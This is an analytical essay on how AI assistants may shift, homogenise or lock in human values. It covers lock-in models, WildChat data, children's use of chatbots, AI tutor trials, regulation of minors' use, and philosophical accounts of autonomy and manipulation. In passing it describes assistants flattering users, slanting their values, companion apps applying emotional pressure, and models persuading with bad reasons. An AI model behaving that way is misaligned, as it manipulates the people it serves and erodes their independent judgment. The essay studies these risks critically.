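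In one mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and tells an AI their current estimate. The AI combines the estimates and announces the result. Everyone treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They become more confident and report this to the AI, which becomes more confident too.

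The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other's reported confidence. Suppose there are *n* people, the AI gives weight *a* to each person's confidence, and each person gives weight *b* to the AI's. If *n* × *a* × *b* is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the true number, but if it is more than 1, the group becomes certain of a false one. Below the threshold, an old opinion carries less weight each time it is repeated, so new measurements eventually outweigh it. Above the threshold, the weight of repeated opinions grows faster than the new evidence, and the group counts early mistakes again and again. With 100 people, even weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

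The calculation leaves out several things that would help prevent lock-in. People in the model never check facts with each other or realise that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could pull a population away from lock-in. They also note that people tend to trust each individual opinion less as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

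The researchers then replaced the numbers with opinions. They used 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate people with views on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which gave them a summary of all their opinions. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from near the middle, at 0.5, to around 0.9.

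This result is strange because the authority only summarizes what others think, and a fair summary should have drawn people toward the middle. The language model's own biases may have caused some of the movement. The simulated people also had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence.

To study real behavior, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts from users' messages, selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured the variety of these concepts by how closely related they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

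The results were more consistent when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in variety turned downward at all three switches with available data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might have attracted people with different tasks, for example. The measure also tracks which subjects people bring up, not their opinions, so users could all ask about abortion and still disagree about it as much as before.

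### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a single number from 0 to 1 can express how much weight people give to personal freedom over duty to others. People's average view, *h*, starts at 0.4, and the view built into a widely used AI model, *m*, starts at 0.7. Each year people move 10% of the way toward the model, and retraining moves the model 5% of the way toward people:

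- new *h* = *h* + 0.10 × (*m* − *h*)
- new *m* = *m* + 0.05 × (*h* − *m*)

| Year | People's view | Model's view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.685 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.644 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 0.620 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 0.592 | 0.604 | 0.012 |

The gap shrinks by 15% a year, and both views settle at 0.6, two thirds of the way from people's starting view to the model's. One can calculate this endpoint directly because 0.05*h* + 0.10*m* stays constant. Each year, the change in *h* adds 0.05 × 0.10 × (*m* − *h*) to this sum, and the change in *m* subtracts the same amount. The sum starts at 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09. When both views equal *x*, the sum is 0.15*x*, so *x* = 0.6.

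The side that moves more slowly has more influence on the result. The model moves half as fast as people, so its starting view counts twice as much as theirs. After a few decades, a survey would show people and AI in close agreement at 0.6. The model would look well aligned, but the survey wouldn't show that most of the change had been in people's views. If developers never retrained the model, people would end up at 0.7. If retraining moved it 50% of the way toward people each year, both would settle at 0.45.

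The example leaves out everything else that affects people's views, such as experience, argument and other people. Suppose experience also pulled people 1% of the way back toward 0.4 each year. Their view would rise to about 0.58 in the first quarter-century and then return toward 0.4 instead of settling at 0.6, but it would take more than two centuries to get halfway back. So even weak independent thinking would eventually reverse the shift, though perhaps not before people had settled the deferred questions. The example also takes 0.4 as a fixed starting point. It doesn't address whether people were right to hold that view, or the separate question of whether this kind of influence is illegitimate.

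### Do people become more alike?

An average doesn't show how much people differ. If everyone in the example moved 10% of the way toward the same model each year, the difference between any two people would shrink by 10% a year and halve in under seven years.

Qiu and colleagues cite several studies that found such a loss of variety in groups using language models, including Padmakumar and He (2023) on writing and Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) on creative ideas. There is less direct evidence about opinions. A biased writing assistant could make a divided population's opinions more alike by pulling everyone toward the same side, but the experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased.

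Ordinary language models give answers that vary less than their users' preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the answers of various language models. It also cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that training on human feedback shifted models toward the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and away from those of older and religious people. If people's views converged on those of the models, some groups' views would have to change more than others'.

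Sycophancy works against homogenisation. An assistant that agrees with everyone would leave a socialist and a libertarian as far apart as before, or further. Qiu and colleagues expect personalised assistants to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. So AI could make people's prose more alike while hardening their disagreements. Studies of writing therefore can't show whether people's values will converge or diverge.

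A loss of variety can make a group worse at finding the truth even when every member improves. Suppose the right answer to some question is 10, and two people guess 6 and 14. Each is off by 4, but their average is right. If an AI persuades both to say 8, each is off by 2, but their average is now off by 2 as well. The same could happen with moral questions, if they have better and worse answers. A long reflection also needs people who hold unpopular views and can defend them.

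### Assistants that hold people to their old values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* raises the concern that AI could hold people to their past values, the opposite of pulling them toward a model's view. Its equations are those of the worked example with some additions, but each person has an assistant that starts from that person's past values. For example, a man might once have told his assistant that he didn't care what happens to fish. The assistant plans his meals and chooses his reading accordingly, so he seldom comes across the arguments that might change his mind.

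In the paper's model, the values that suit people's circumstances change as those circumstances do. People learn from experience but always lag behind. An assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + *α*/*λ*, where *α* is how strongly it pulls people toward its record of their values and *λ* is how quickly it updates that record. Both are 0.1 by default, so the lag doubles. If the assistant updated its record five times as fast, the lag would be only 20% longer than with no assistant.

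After a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, simulated people with a weak assistant recovered quickly, while those with a strong one stayed stuck and kept using it because it still agreed with them. The paper calls this a "trust trap", and sycophancy makes it harder to escape. If institutions follow public opinion, they slow down too, which leaves people with less new experience to learn from.

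These results depend on the assumption that circumstances always push values in a good direction. The paper acknowledges that an assistant tied to people's past values could protect those values if society were moving toward, for example, weaker human rights. Someone who worries about AI-driven change in the interim might want such an assistant, even though it would slow moral learning.

Faster updating helps in this model, and it helped people keep their own view in the worked example. But in the model by Qiu and colleagues, an AI that gives more weight to what people tell it is more likely to lock in their mistakes. Giving users' views more weight is a good idea only if those users aren't mostly repeating what the AI told them.

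### When AI makes people cooperate

A population's values can change without anyone changing their mind if people with certain values do better than others. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows how an AI designed to make people behave well could have this effect.

The paper's model pairs strangers, who can each cooperate or defect. In its numerical illustration, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other person earns nothing. Selfish people always want to defect. Conditional cooperators prefer to cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do so. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

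Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everyone defects and earns 1. Now suppose people can act through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and the other person can see who is using it. By Ao and Wu's formula, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. The others keep an unrestricted AI and cooperate whenever they meet a user of the moral one. Conditional cooperators now earn about 1.3 on average, but selfish people earn about 2.1 because they can exploit the moral AI's users.

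Everyone is better off at first. But Ao and Wu assume that types who earn more become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% toward one sixth. By then nobody wants the moral AI, and everyone defects and earns 1 again. Without the AI, the share would have stayed at 40%, because both types earned the same.

How far the decline goes depends on details of the technology. If people can't always see which AI a stranger is using, fewer people adopt the moral one and the decline stops earlier. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, it stays attractive for longer and the decline goes further. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't use the moral AI, everybody may adopt it and selfish people would lose their advantage, though other possible outcomes still favor selfish people.

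The paper is pure theory, and it makes the strong assumption that higher earners spread their preferences. Real people also choose their friends and business partners, and they punish cheats. If preferences spread mainly through upbringing, the process would take generations and matter little in a short interim. But it would be hard to detect, because each person's values would stay the same and their behavior would at first improve.

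### Value collapse

People's values might also become simpler. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "value collapse" for a drift from a rich set of values toward thin goals that are easy to optimise, an idea it credits to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In its example, someone tells an assistant that she wants to live healthily. She may mean having energy and enjoying movement, but an assistant can more easily help her improve her blood tests. If she follows its advice for long enough, she may come to think of health as good test results.

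Institutions can also replace values with metrics. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily users for the platform, then ad impressions for advertisers, then quarterly revenue. In education, pressure to raise test scores can leave the public debating how to raise them, without anyone proposing that schools aim for creative or well-rounded citizens.

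Simple measures are often useful. A blood test can reveal an illness in someone who feels well, and strangers can cooperate more easily on a goal they can count. Measures do harm when people forget what they were meant to track. Edelman and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how often this happens.

Value collapse would be hard to find with a survey, because someone who said she valued health before the collapse would say the same afterward. It could also make the deferred questions look easier than they are. If people came to judge a society by average lifespan and reported satisfaction, they might quickly agree on which future is best, because they had stopped caring about many of the things that once made them disagree.

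## What changes when children grow up with AI tutors and companions?

Today's adults formed most of their values before chatbots existed, but if the interim lasts decades, the people who settle the deferred questions will have grown up with AI. After 40 years, most people alive would have spent some or all of their childhood in the interim.

Growing up with AI also removes a comparison that helps adults notice a change in themselves. Nadia, whose assistant flattered her, had an original standard for judging its later replies. Former cult members can remember what they believed before they joined. Suppose a girl has asked an AI tutor about everything since she was five, and its answers have always given personal freedom a little more weight than duty. She has never held different values that she could compare with her current ones. If someone asked whether she approved of how she acquired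 her values, she would have to use those same values to answer.

Someone who grows up with AI tutors and companions might notice their influence, even though she can't compare her views with ones she held before it began. People raised in strict religious communities can't make that comparison either, yet some of them leave and criticise their upbringing. Something from outside often helps them, such as a library book or a cousin who lives differently. Children who grow up with AI would need outside comparisons too, and these could be scarce if most other children use the same few systems.

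### How many children use AI, and for what?

The fullest recent figures come from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 conducted by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in March 2026. It found that 86% had used AI and 24% used it every day. The definition of AI included summaries in search results, but 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Older children were more likely to ask AI for advice.

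| Share of AI users who had used it for | Age 9–12 | Age 13–15 | Age 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Health or body questions | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Decisions about their future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Most children still preferred to ask a person. For advice on a decision about their future, 75% would go first to a trusted adult, 14% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Chatbots were more popular for schoolwork, where 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds would ask one first.

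An earlier survey found much less personal use. Pew Research Center (2026) asked US teenagers aged 13 to 17 about chatbots in autumn 2025, and 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. According to Courthouse News, 64% of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed used chatbots at all. In the Common Sense survey, the share who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI works out at about 32% of all children, including those who never used it. Use may have grown in the six months between the surveys, but the difference in wording probably matters more. A boy who asks a chatbot how to answer a rude text has discussed a personal problem, but he might not call it emotional support.

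Definitions matter even more for companions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that half of teenagers used them regularly. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that this could include general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as apps built for companionship, so the 3 in 4 figure doesn't mean that three quarters of American teenagers had an AI friend.

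### Loneliness, dependence and trust

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, averaging 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

These are only correlations, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. AI might leave children less time for friends, or children who are already lonely might turn to AI. Common Sense Media plans to repeat the survey every year with new children, which will show how habits change. To find out whether AI use comes before loneliness or after it, researchers would have to follow the same children for years.

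The evidence on dependence has similar limits. Among daily users, 42% said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without AI for a month. Of the children who used AI for homework every day, 28% said they had difficulty starting or finishing homework without it. Some of these children may have lost the habit of working alone, but others may use AI daily because they always found homework hard. Children who struggled to stay focused on assignments were more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56%, compared with 45% of other children).

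Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of US teenagers use AI for schoolwork, nearly two thirds of them in ways that offload critical thinking. These figures are based on students' own reports of how they use AI and don't measure how well they can think without it.

AI may affect teenagers more strongly than adults. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes adolescence as a time when identity is forming and the drive for autonomy develops faster than critical judgment. It warns that chatbots which simulate intimacy and offer validation without consequences could displace real relationships and weaken the skills teenagers are supposed to be developing. For example, a girl who insults a friend has to notice that he is hurt, apologise and accept that he may stay angry. An AI companion would let her skip this.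 But a shy girl might also rehearse the apology with a chatbot and then find the courage to make it.

How much children trust AI matters as much as how often they use it. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, cites seven studies in which children saw AI as intellectually superior. It also describes children who know a chatbot is a machine but play along as if it were a person. In the Common Sense survey, a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. Only half of all the children surveyed had heard from a school or teacher how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

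### Three trials of AI tutors

The evidence on learning is better than the evidence on social life, because researchers have tested AI tutors in randomized trials. Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results. The third involved university students, so it is included for comparison, not as evidence about children.

| Place | Participants | Length | Average effect, in standard deviations |
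|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | 8 weeks | Math scores up 0.26 |
| Tennessee | Students in remedial math at 18 middle schools | 2 school years | Math scores up 0.06 to 0.08 per year |
| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors | 1 semester | Final grades down 0.37 among sections of the same course |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers assigned half the classrooms to use Gemini in half their math lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini was in a mode meant to guide students, and only about 2% of its messages gave direct solutions. The average gain would move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

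The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at math gained more, so the lessons may have widened the gap between them and weaker students. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Google and Fab AI stress that the teachers were essential, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if a child learned from Gemini alone.

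In one Tennessee study, an AI tutor may have contributed very little to students' gains. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied students who used the Khan Academy practice website in daily remedial sessions with its tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Other grades in the same schools continued their usual remedial lessons, some of which used software without a conversational tutor. The gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy practice without AI.

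Students made little use of the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a higher figure, the estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. But that figure is for the whole program, including the practice, so it doesn't show that the tutor helped.

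The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of the instructors a chatbot that could draw on their course materials. Students with access got lower grades and participated much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions. About 74% of requests to the chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation.

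Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the chatbot caused the lower grades, because only about 15% of students with access ever used it. His objection is strong. The average loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations. If it came only from the 15% who used the chatbot, those students would have lost an average of almost two standard deviations, enough to drop a middling student into the bottom 3% of the class. Some other difference between the two groups of instructors, such as how they graded, seems more likely to explain the loss. The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the semester with the chatbot set to guide students instead of answering directly.

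*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result. AI activities designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Oreopoulos and Low also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. So an AI tutor can help or hinder students, depending on its design and how teachers and students use it.

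### Independent judgment

All of these trials measured test scores or grades. If a student can solve an equation without help, that is some evidence against deskilling in math, but it doesn't show whether she would question a tutor that was wrong or form an opinion on a subject the tutor had never raised.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) comes somewhat closer. In its classroom experiment, students wrote an essay alone and then revised it with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot that pointed out weaknesses in their argument and asked critical questions, while others used a general educational one. But students had the chatbot's help throughout the revision and didn't write another essay without it, so the experiment can't show whether they got better at criticising their own arguments.

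The most direct test of whether children resist a machine's wrong answers predates modern chatbots. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch with 43 British children aged 7 to 9. The children had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Some answered alone, and others answered after three small humanoid robots. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all the robots gave the same wrong answer.

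In those rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children who were alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. They did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. Adults in a parallel experiment resisted the robots, though they went along with three people who gave wrong answers.

The experiment was small, and it had no group of children who answered after other children, so it can't show whether robots influence a child more than classmates do. It also measured what children said in front of others, and some may have seen the right answer but not said it. The adults could check the robots' answers by looking at the lines, whereas in the film trivia experiments, adults who couldn't check readily adopted an AI's wrong answers.

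Children can learn to distrust a machine that keeps making mistakes, but a good AI tutor would rarely make a mistake that a seven-year-old could spot. A randomised trial of AI tutors could end by giving all the pupils a confident but weak argument about an unfamiliar moral question. The researchers could then compare how many pupils objected when the argument came from an AI, a teacher or another child.

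### The right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". A small child can't yet choose a religion, a career or a spouse, but Feinberg thought that others must keep these choices open until she is old enough to make them. They can violate her right in advance by closing off options while she is young.

One of his examples was a 1972 US Supreme Court case about Amish families in Wisconsin who refused to send their children to school after eighth grade. The court sided with the parents, who wanted to pass on a way of life they valued. But a boy who leaves school at 14 to work on a farm will find it hard to become a doctor, even if he wants to at 20.

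An AI tutor could widen a child's future. It could teach the boy biology after his parents had taken him out of school, and explain other religions without anger or embarrassment. But it could also narrow a child's future less obviously. If it always told her which career suited her and which side was right in a quarrel, she might reach adulthood with many options and little practice in choosing between them. That would violate Feinberg's right fairly clearly, because all her other choices depend on her ability to weigh them.

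It is less clear that a change in her values would violate her right to an open future. The girl whose tutor leaned toward personal freedom could still join a convent or care for her parents at home, though she may be less likely to want to. Feinberg's idea is therefore a better objection to weakened deliberative capacity than to changed values, unless the influence is so strong that she can no longer take the alternatives seriously.

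The idea also has a well-known difficulty, because no upbringing can keep every option open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up other things, and so does a child who never practises anything. Parents can't avoid passing on values either, since even a home where nobody cared about anything would shape its children. Feinberg accepted that others form a child's character at first, but he thought that the child gradually takes over, and that good parents make room for the tastes and talents she shows.

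Someone who favors AI tutors could reply that every child's values come from other people, and that a patient tutor is a gentler influence than many parents. Parents decide where a child lives, whom she meets and often what she may read, and they can withdraw affection if she disagrees, while a tutor has none of this power. A tutor might also widen the options of children whom schools serve badly. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI math tutor in Arizona that children could talk to through a cartoon version of their own teacher. It spoke Spanish and six other languages and appeared to engage some students who are often hard to reach, including English learners and students with disabilities, but the study couldn't show that it raised their scores.

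This reply seems right about a single child. A good tutor probably gives a girl in a strict family a more open future, provided her parents can't set it to avoid subjects they dislike. The reply is weaker for a whole generation, because strict families make different mistakes, while children with the same tutor would tend to share its mistakes. A teenager can also usually say what her parents believe and argue with it, but she may not notice that a tutor's answers favor any view.

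### Rules for minors

Governments have begun to regulate children's use of chatbots, but mostly to prevent sexual content, self-harm and excessive use. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. In September 2026 the state's governor signed more laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

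The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing. The inquiry is separate from the broader investigation that CBS News reported in September 2026 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

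Other countries have taken different approaches:

- Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Separate industry codes, in effect since March 2026, require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from minors.
- China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates human personalities. Under the draft, minors would need a guardian's consent to use such services for emotional companionship, and companies would have to offer a special mode for minors with time limits.
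- The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament also called in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with parental consent allowing use from 13, but its resolution isn't binding.

Most of these rules concern dangers that a parent or regulator could recognise in a single conversation. Time limits might also reduce slower influences, such as a constant slant in moral advice, but a tutor with that slant could still comply with every rule about sexual content, self-harm and breaks.

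Companies set their own age limits. In July 2025, according to Axios, OpenAI required users to be at least 13 and Anthropic required them to be at least 18. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities, stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media notes that it did so after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides. Age limits work only if companies know how old their users are. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 64% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI on their own device and 47% on a school device.

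## Is AI influence different in kind from ordinary cultural influence?

Other people have always helped shape everyone's values. A woman who cares about honesty probably learned this from her parents, and in another century or religion she might have cared more about obedience. Employers, advertisers, wars and chance friendships have also changed what people value. If no one's values were free of outside influence before AI, it isn't obvious what AI could spoil.

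No experiment can settle this objection, because someone who makes it can accept that AI will change people's values a great deal and deny only that this would be worse than what churches, markets and schools have always done. Some philosophers go further and argue that culture and relationships partly make people who they are, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) links to Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor. Someone who tried to step back from all of these influences and choose her values afresh would still be thinking in a language she got from others.

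Another of the encyclopedia's entries, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), offers part of an answer. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other. Suppose Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush as cover to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, a company isn't entitled to shape people on purpose just because accidents of birth shape everyone. But this reply covers only deliberate influence, and AI could change people's values without anyone intending it, as when training rewards whatever users approve of.

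People also already distinguish between kinds of influence. A man who joins a monastery after years of thought and a man who joins a sect after its members have kept him awake for a week both owe their new values to others, but few would say the two cases are alike. Autonomy, in this debate, means governing oneself by values that are in some sense one's own, and the encyclopedia's entry on the subject holds that any plausible account must count most adults as having at least a basic form of it. So a theory of which influences undermine autonomy can't object to AI influence on grounds that apply equally to everyone's upbringing.

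### When are values a person's own?

Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they disagree about why. Harry Frankfurt's answer depends only on the person's present desires, including their desires about those desires. If one addict hates craving a drug and another is content to crave it, then on Frankfurt's view the craving is foreign to the first but belongs to the second, even if neither could resist it.

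If Frankfurt is right, a value shaped by AI is a person's own if they endorse it. The man whose assistant always presented family obligations as burdens now cares less about living near his parents. On Frankfurt's view, his new priorities are his own if he approves of them, however he came by them. The philosopher Taylor Cyr gives the standard objection that a brainwashed person could also meet Frankfurt's conditions if the brainwashing changed what she approves of.

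Sharma and colleagues faced this difficulty in their study of Claude. They didn't count a changed view as harm if the user had reflected on it and felt it authentically represented her values. That test is sensible for most conversations, but it would miss a persuader thorough enough to make the user feel this way about the new view.

John Christman adds that a value is a person's own only if she would not reject the way she acquired it, were she to look into it. A man who loves his country's army may learn that his school invented the heroic stories he grew up with. If he feels cheated, the value was not fully his. A woman who learns that she values thrift because her grandmother was poor will probably not mind. Christman can therefore distinguish deceit from ordinary upbringing without assuming that anyone's values are free of outside influence.

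Christman's condition is close to the usual definition of value corruption, and some people already say they would object to AI influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions and others feared bias. But people's attitudes to influence can change along with their other values. If an assistant had gradually persuaded someone that only results matter, she might not care how it persuaded her. Christman therefore requires that nothing distort her reflection, so the condition also needs an account of what counts as distortion. The condition can also be too strict. A woman who became compassionate because other children bullied her may hate the bullying and still regard her compassion as her own.

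Alfred Mele invented a case that challenges Frankfurt's theory. Ann is a philosopher who works all the time because she values philosophy above almost everything. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, thinks it over and approves. She and Ann now have the same values and the same attitude toward them, yet most people feel that only Ann's devotion is her own. If so, no theory that ignores how people came to have their values can be right. The case is also awkward for Christman, since the new Beth might be grateful to the dean if she found out.

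Mele explains that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values, and left her with values she can't easily give up. By this standard, most AI advice looks harmless. A user who becomes a vegetarian after fifty conversations about farm animals had fifty chances to disagree, so she is more like Ann than Beth. The standard is less helpful for children. A five-year-old with an AI tutor has few settled values and little ability to assess them, so neither the tutor nor her parents have much to bypass.

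It may also matter that the dean acted deliberately. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett argues that a form of freedom he calls "social autonomy" explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and stranger cases like Beth's. If the trouble lies in one person's power over another, a slant that a company chose for its assistant would be worse than one that emerged by accident in training. The accidental slant would be more like a change caused by illness or the weather, which may be unfortunate but puts no one under anyone's control.

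### Sour grapes

People can also come to want less because they have fewer options. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a 1983 book, begins with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. He asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants. By his own account, the fox would lose nothing if he were kept from the grapes, but only because he has given up on them.

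Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain what is wrong with the fox's change of mind. Its unconscious origin can't be the whole problem, because many preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food or sleep. Colburn thinks the fox's preference depends on his not knowing its cause. If he realised that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing it. By contrast, a violinist who injures her hand and deliberately learns to love conducting knows what she is doing. Colburn thinks this kind of planning can support autonomy.

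Suppose AI systems take over running a town. Residents who used to enjoy public meetings come to say that politics was always tedious. Years later, when asked whether humans should govern themselves in the long run, they say no. A poll would record this as their considered view, when it might only show that they had got used to losing the option. A minimal target is supposed to keep options open, but a formally open option is of little use if people have gone so long without it that they no longer want it.

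The residents could also be right. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Some residents may have noticed that they prefer having their evenings free. Colburn's idea suggests testing this by explaining to the residents how their opinion might have formed and seeing whether they still hold it.

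None of these theories requires a person's values to be free of outside influence, so the opening objection doesn't defeat them. But they also don't imply that all AI influence is objectionable. Some AI-shaped values would be acceptable under each theory, and some values that came from parents or priests would not.

### Two explanations of brainwashing

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada describes a dispute about why people regard brainwashing victims as unfree. One explanation is that the victims lack ultimate control over what they do. The other is that brainwashing has damaged their psychological capacities, including those involved in making choices.

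Nobody chose the influences that made them who they are, so if the problem is that people lack ultimate control over who they become, AI adds nothing new. Damage to their capacity to deliberate is different, since most upbringings leave people able to question what they learned. The objection that people have always got their values from others is therefore much stronger against the worry about changed values than against the worry about deliberative capacity.

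According to the encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy, some philosophers also hold that people need a degree of self-trust to form their own point of view, and that others can prevent them from developing that self-trust. This would apply to the users who told Claude they trusted its judgment more than their own. They might lose some autonomy even if Claude never changed any of their values.

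### Reasons, tricks and pressure

A different approach is to ask whether the method of influence was fair. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation sorts most definitions into three groups, and each has trouble accounting for everyday examples.

- **Bypassing reason.** A subliminal advertisement that worked would be a clear case. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. If manipulation instead included every influence that isn't rational, it would include a photograph of a smoker's lungs and a clean shirt at a job interview.
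- **Trickery.** Iago gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Flattery from a chatbot could fit this description, if it gives a user too high an opinion of her own arguments. Peer pressure doesn't fit, because the victim may understand the situation perfectly well.
- **Pressure.** Nagging and emotional blackmail work by making refusal unpleasant. A chatbot seldom has anything to withhold, though a companion app that acted hurt whenever its user logged off would be an exception.

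Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Their definition fits a biased writing assistant well. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would call some nagging manipulative.

Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" is more useful for AI. A good doctor recommends an operation because it would help, and wouldn't recommend it otherwise. A salesman on commission recommends whatever pays him most. His advice may be right and all his arguments true, but he would have given the same advice if it were wrong. Claudia Mills similarly writes that for a manipulator, "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". A system that learned to persuade by keeping whatever worked would likewise use bad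 reasons when they worked, which may help explain why language models became less accurate as researchers made them more persuasive.

The word "deliberately" causes difficulty because an AI can lead users to believe things for bad reasons without anyone at the company wanting that. Michael Klenk's definition avoids this problem by counting people as manipulators even if they are merely negligent, using a method without caring whether it shows people any reason to agree. A company that trained its model on approval ratings and never asked why users approved would fit that description.

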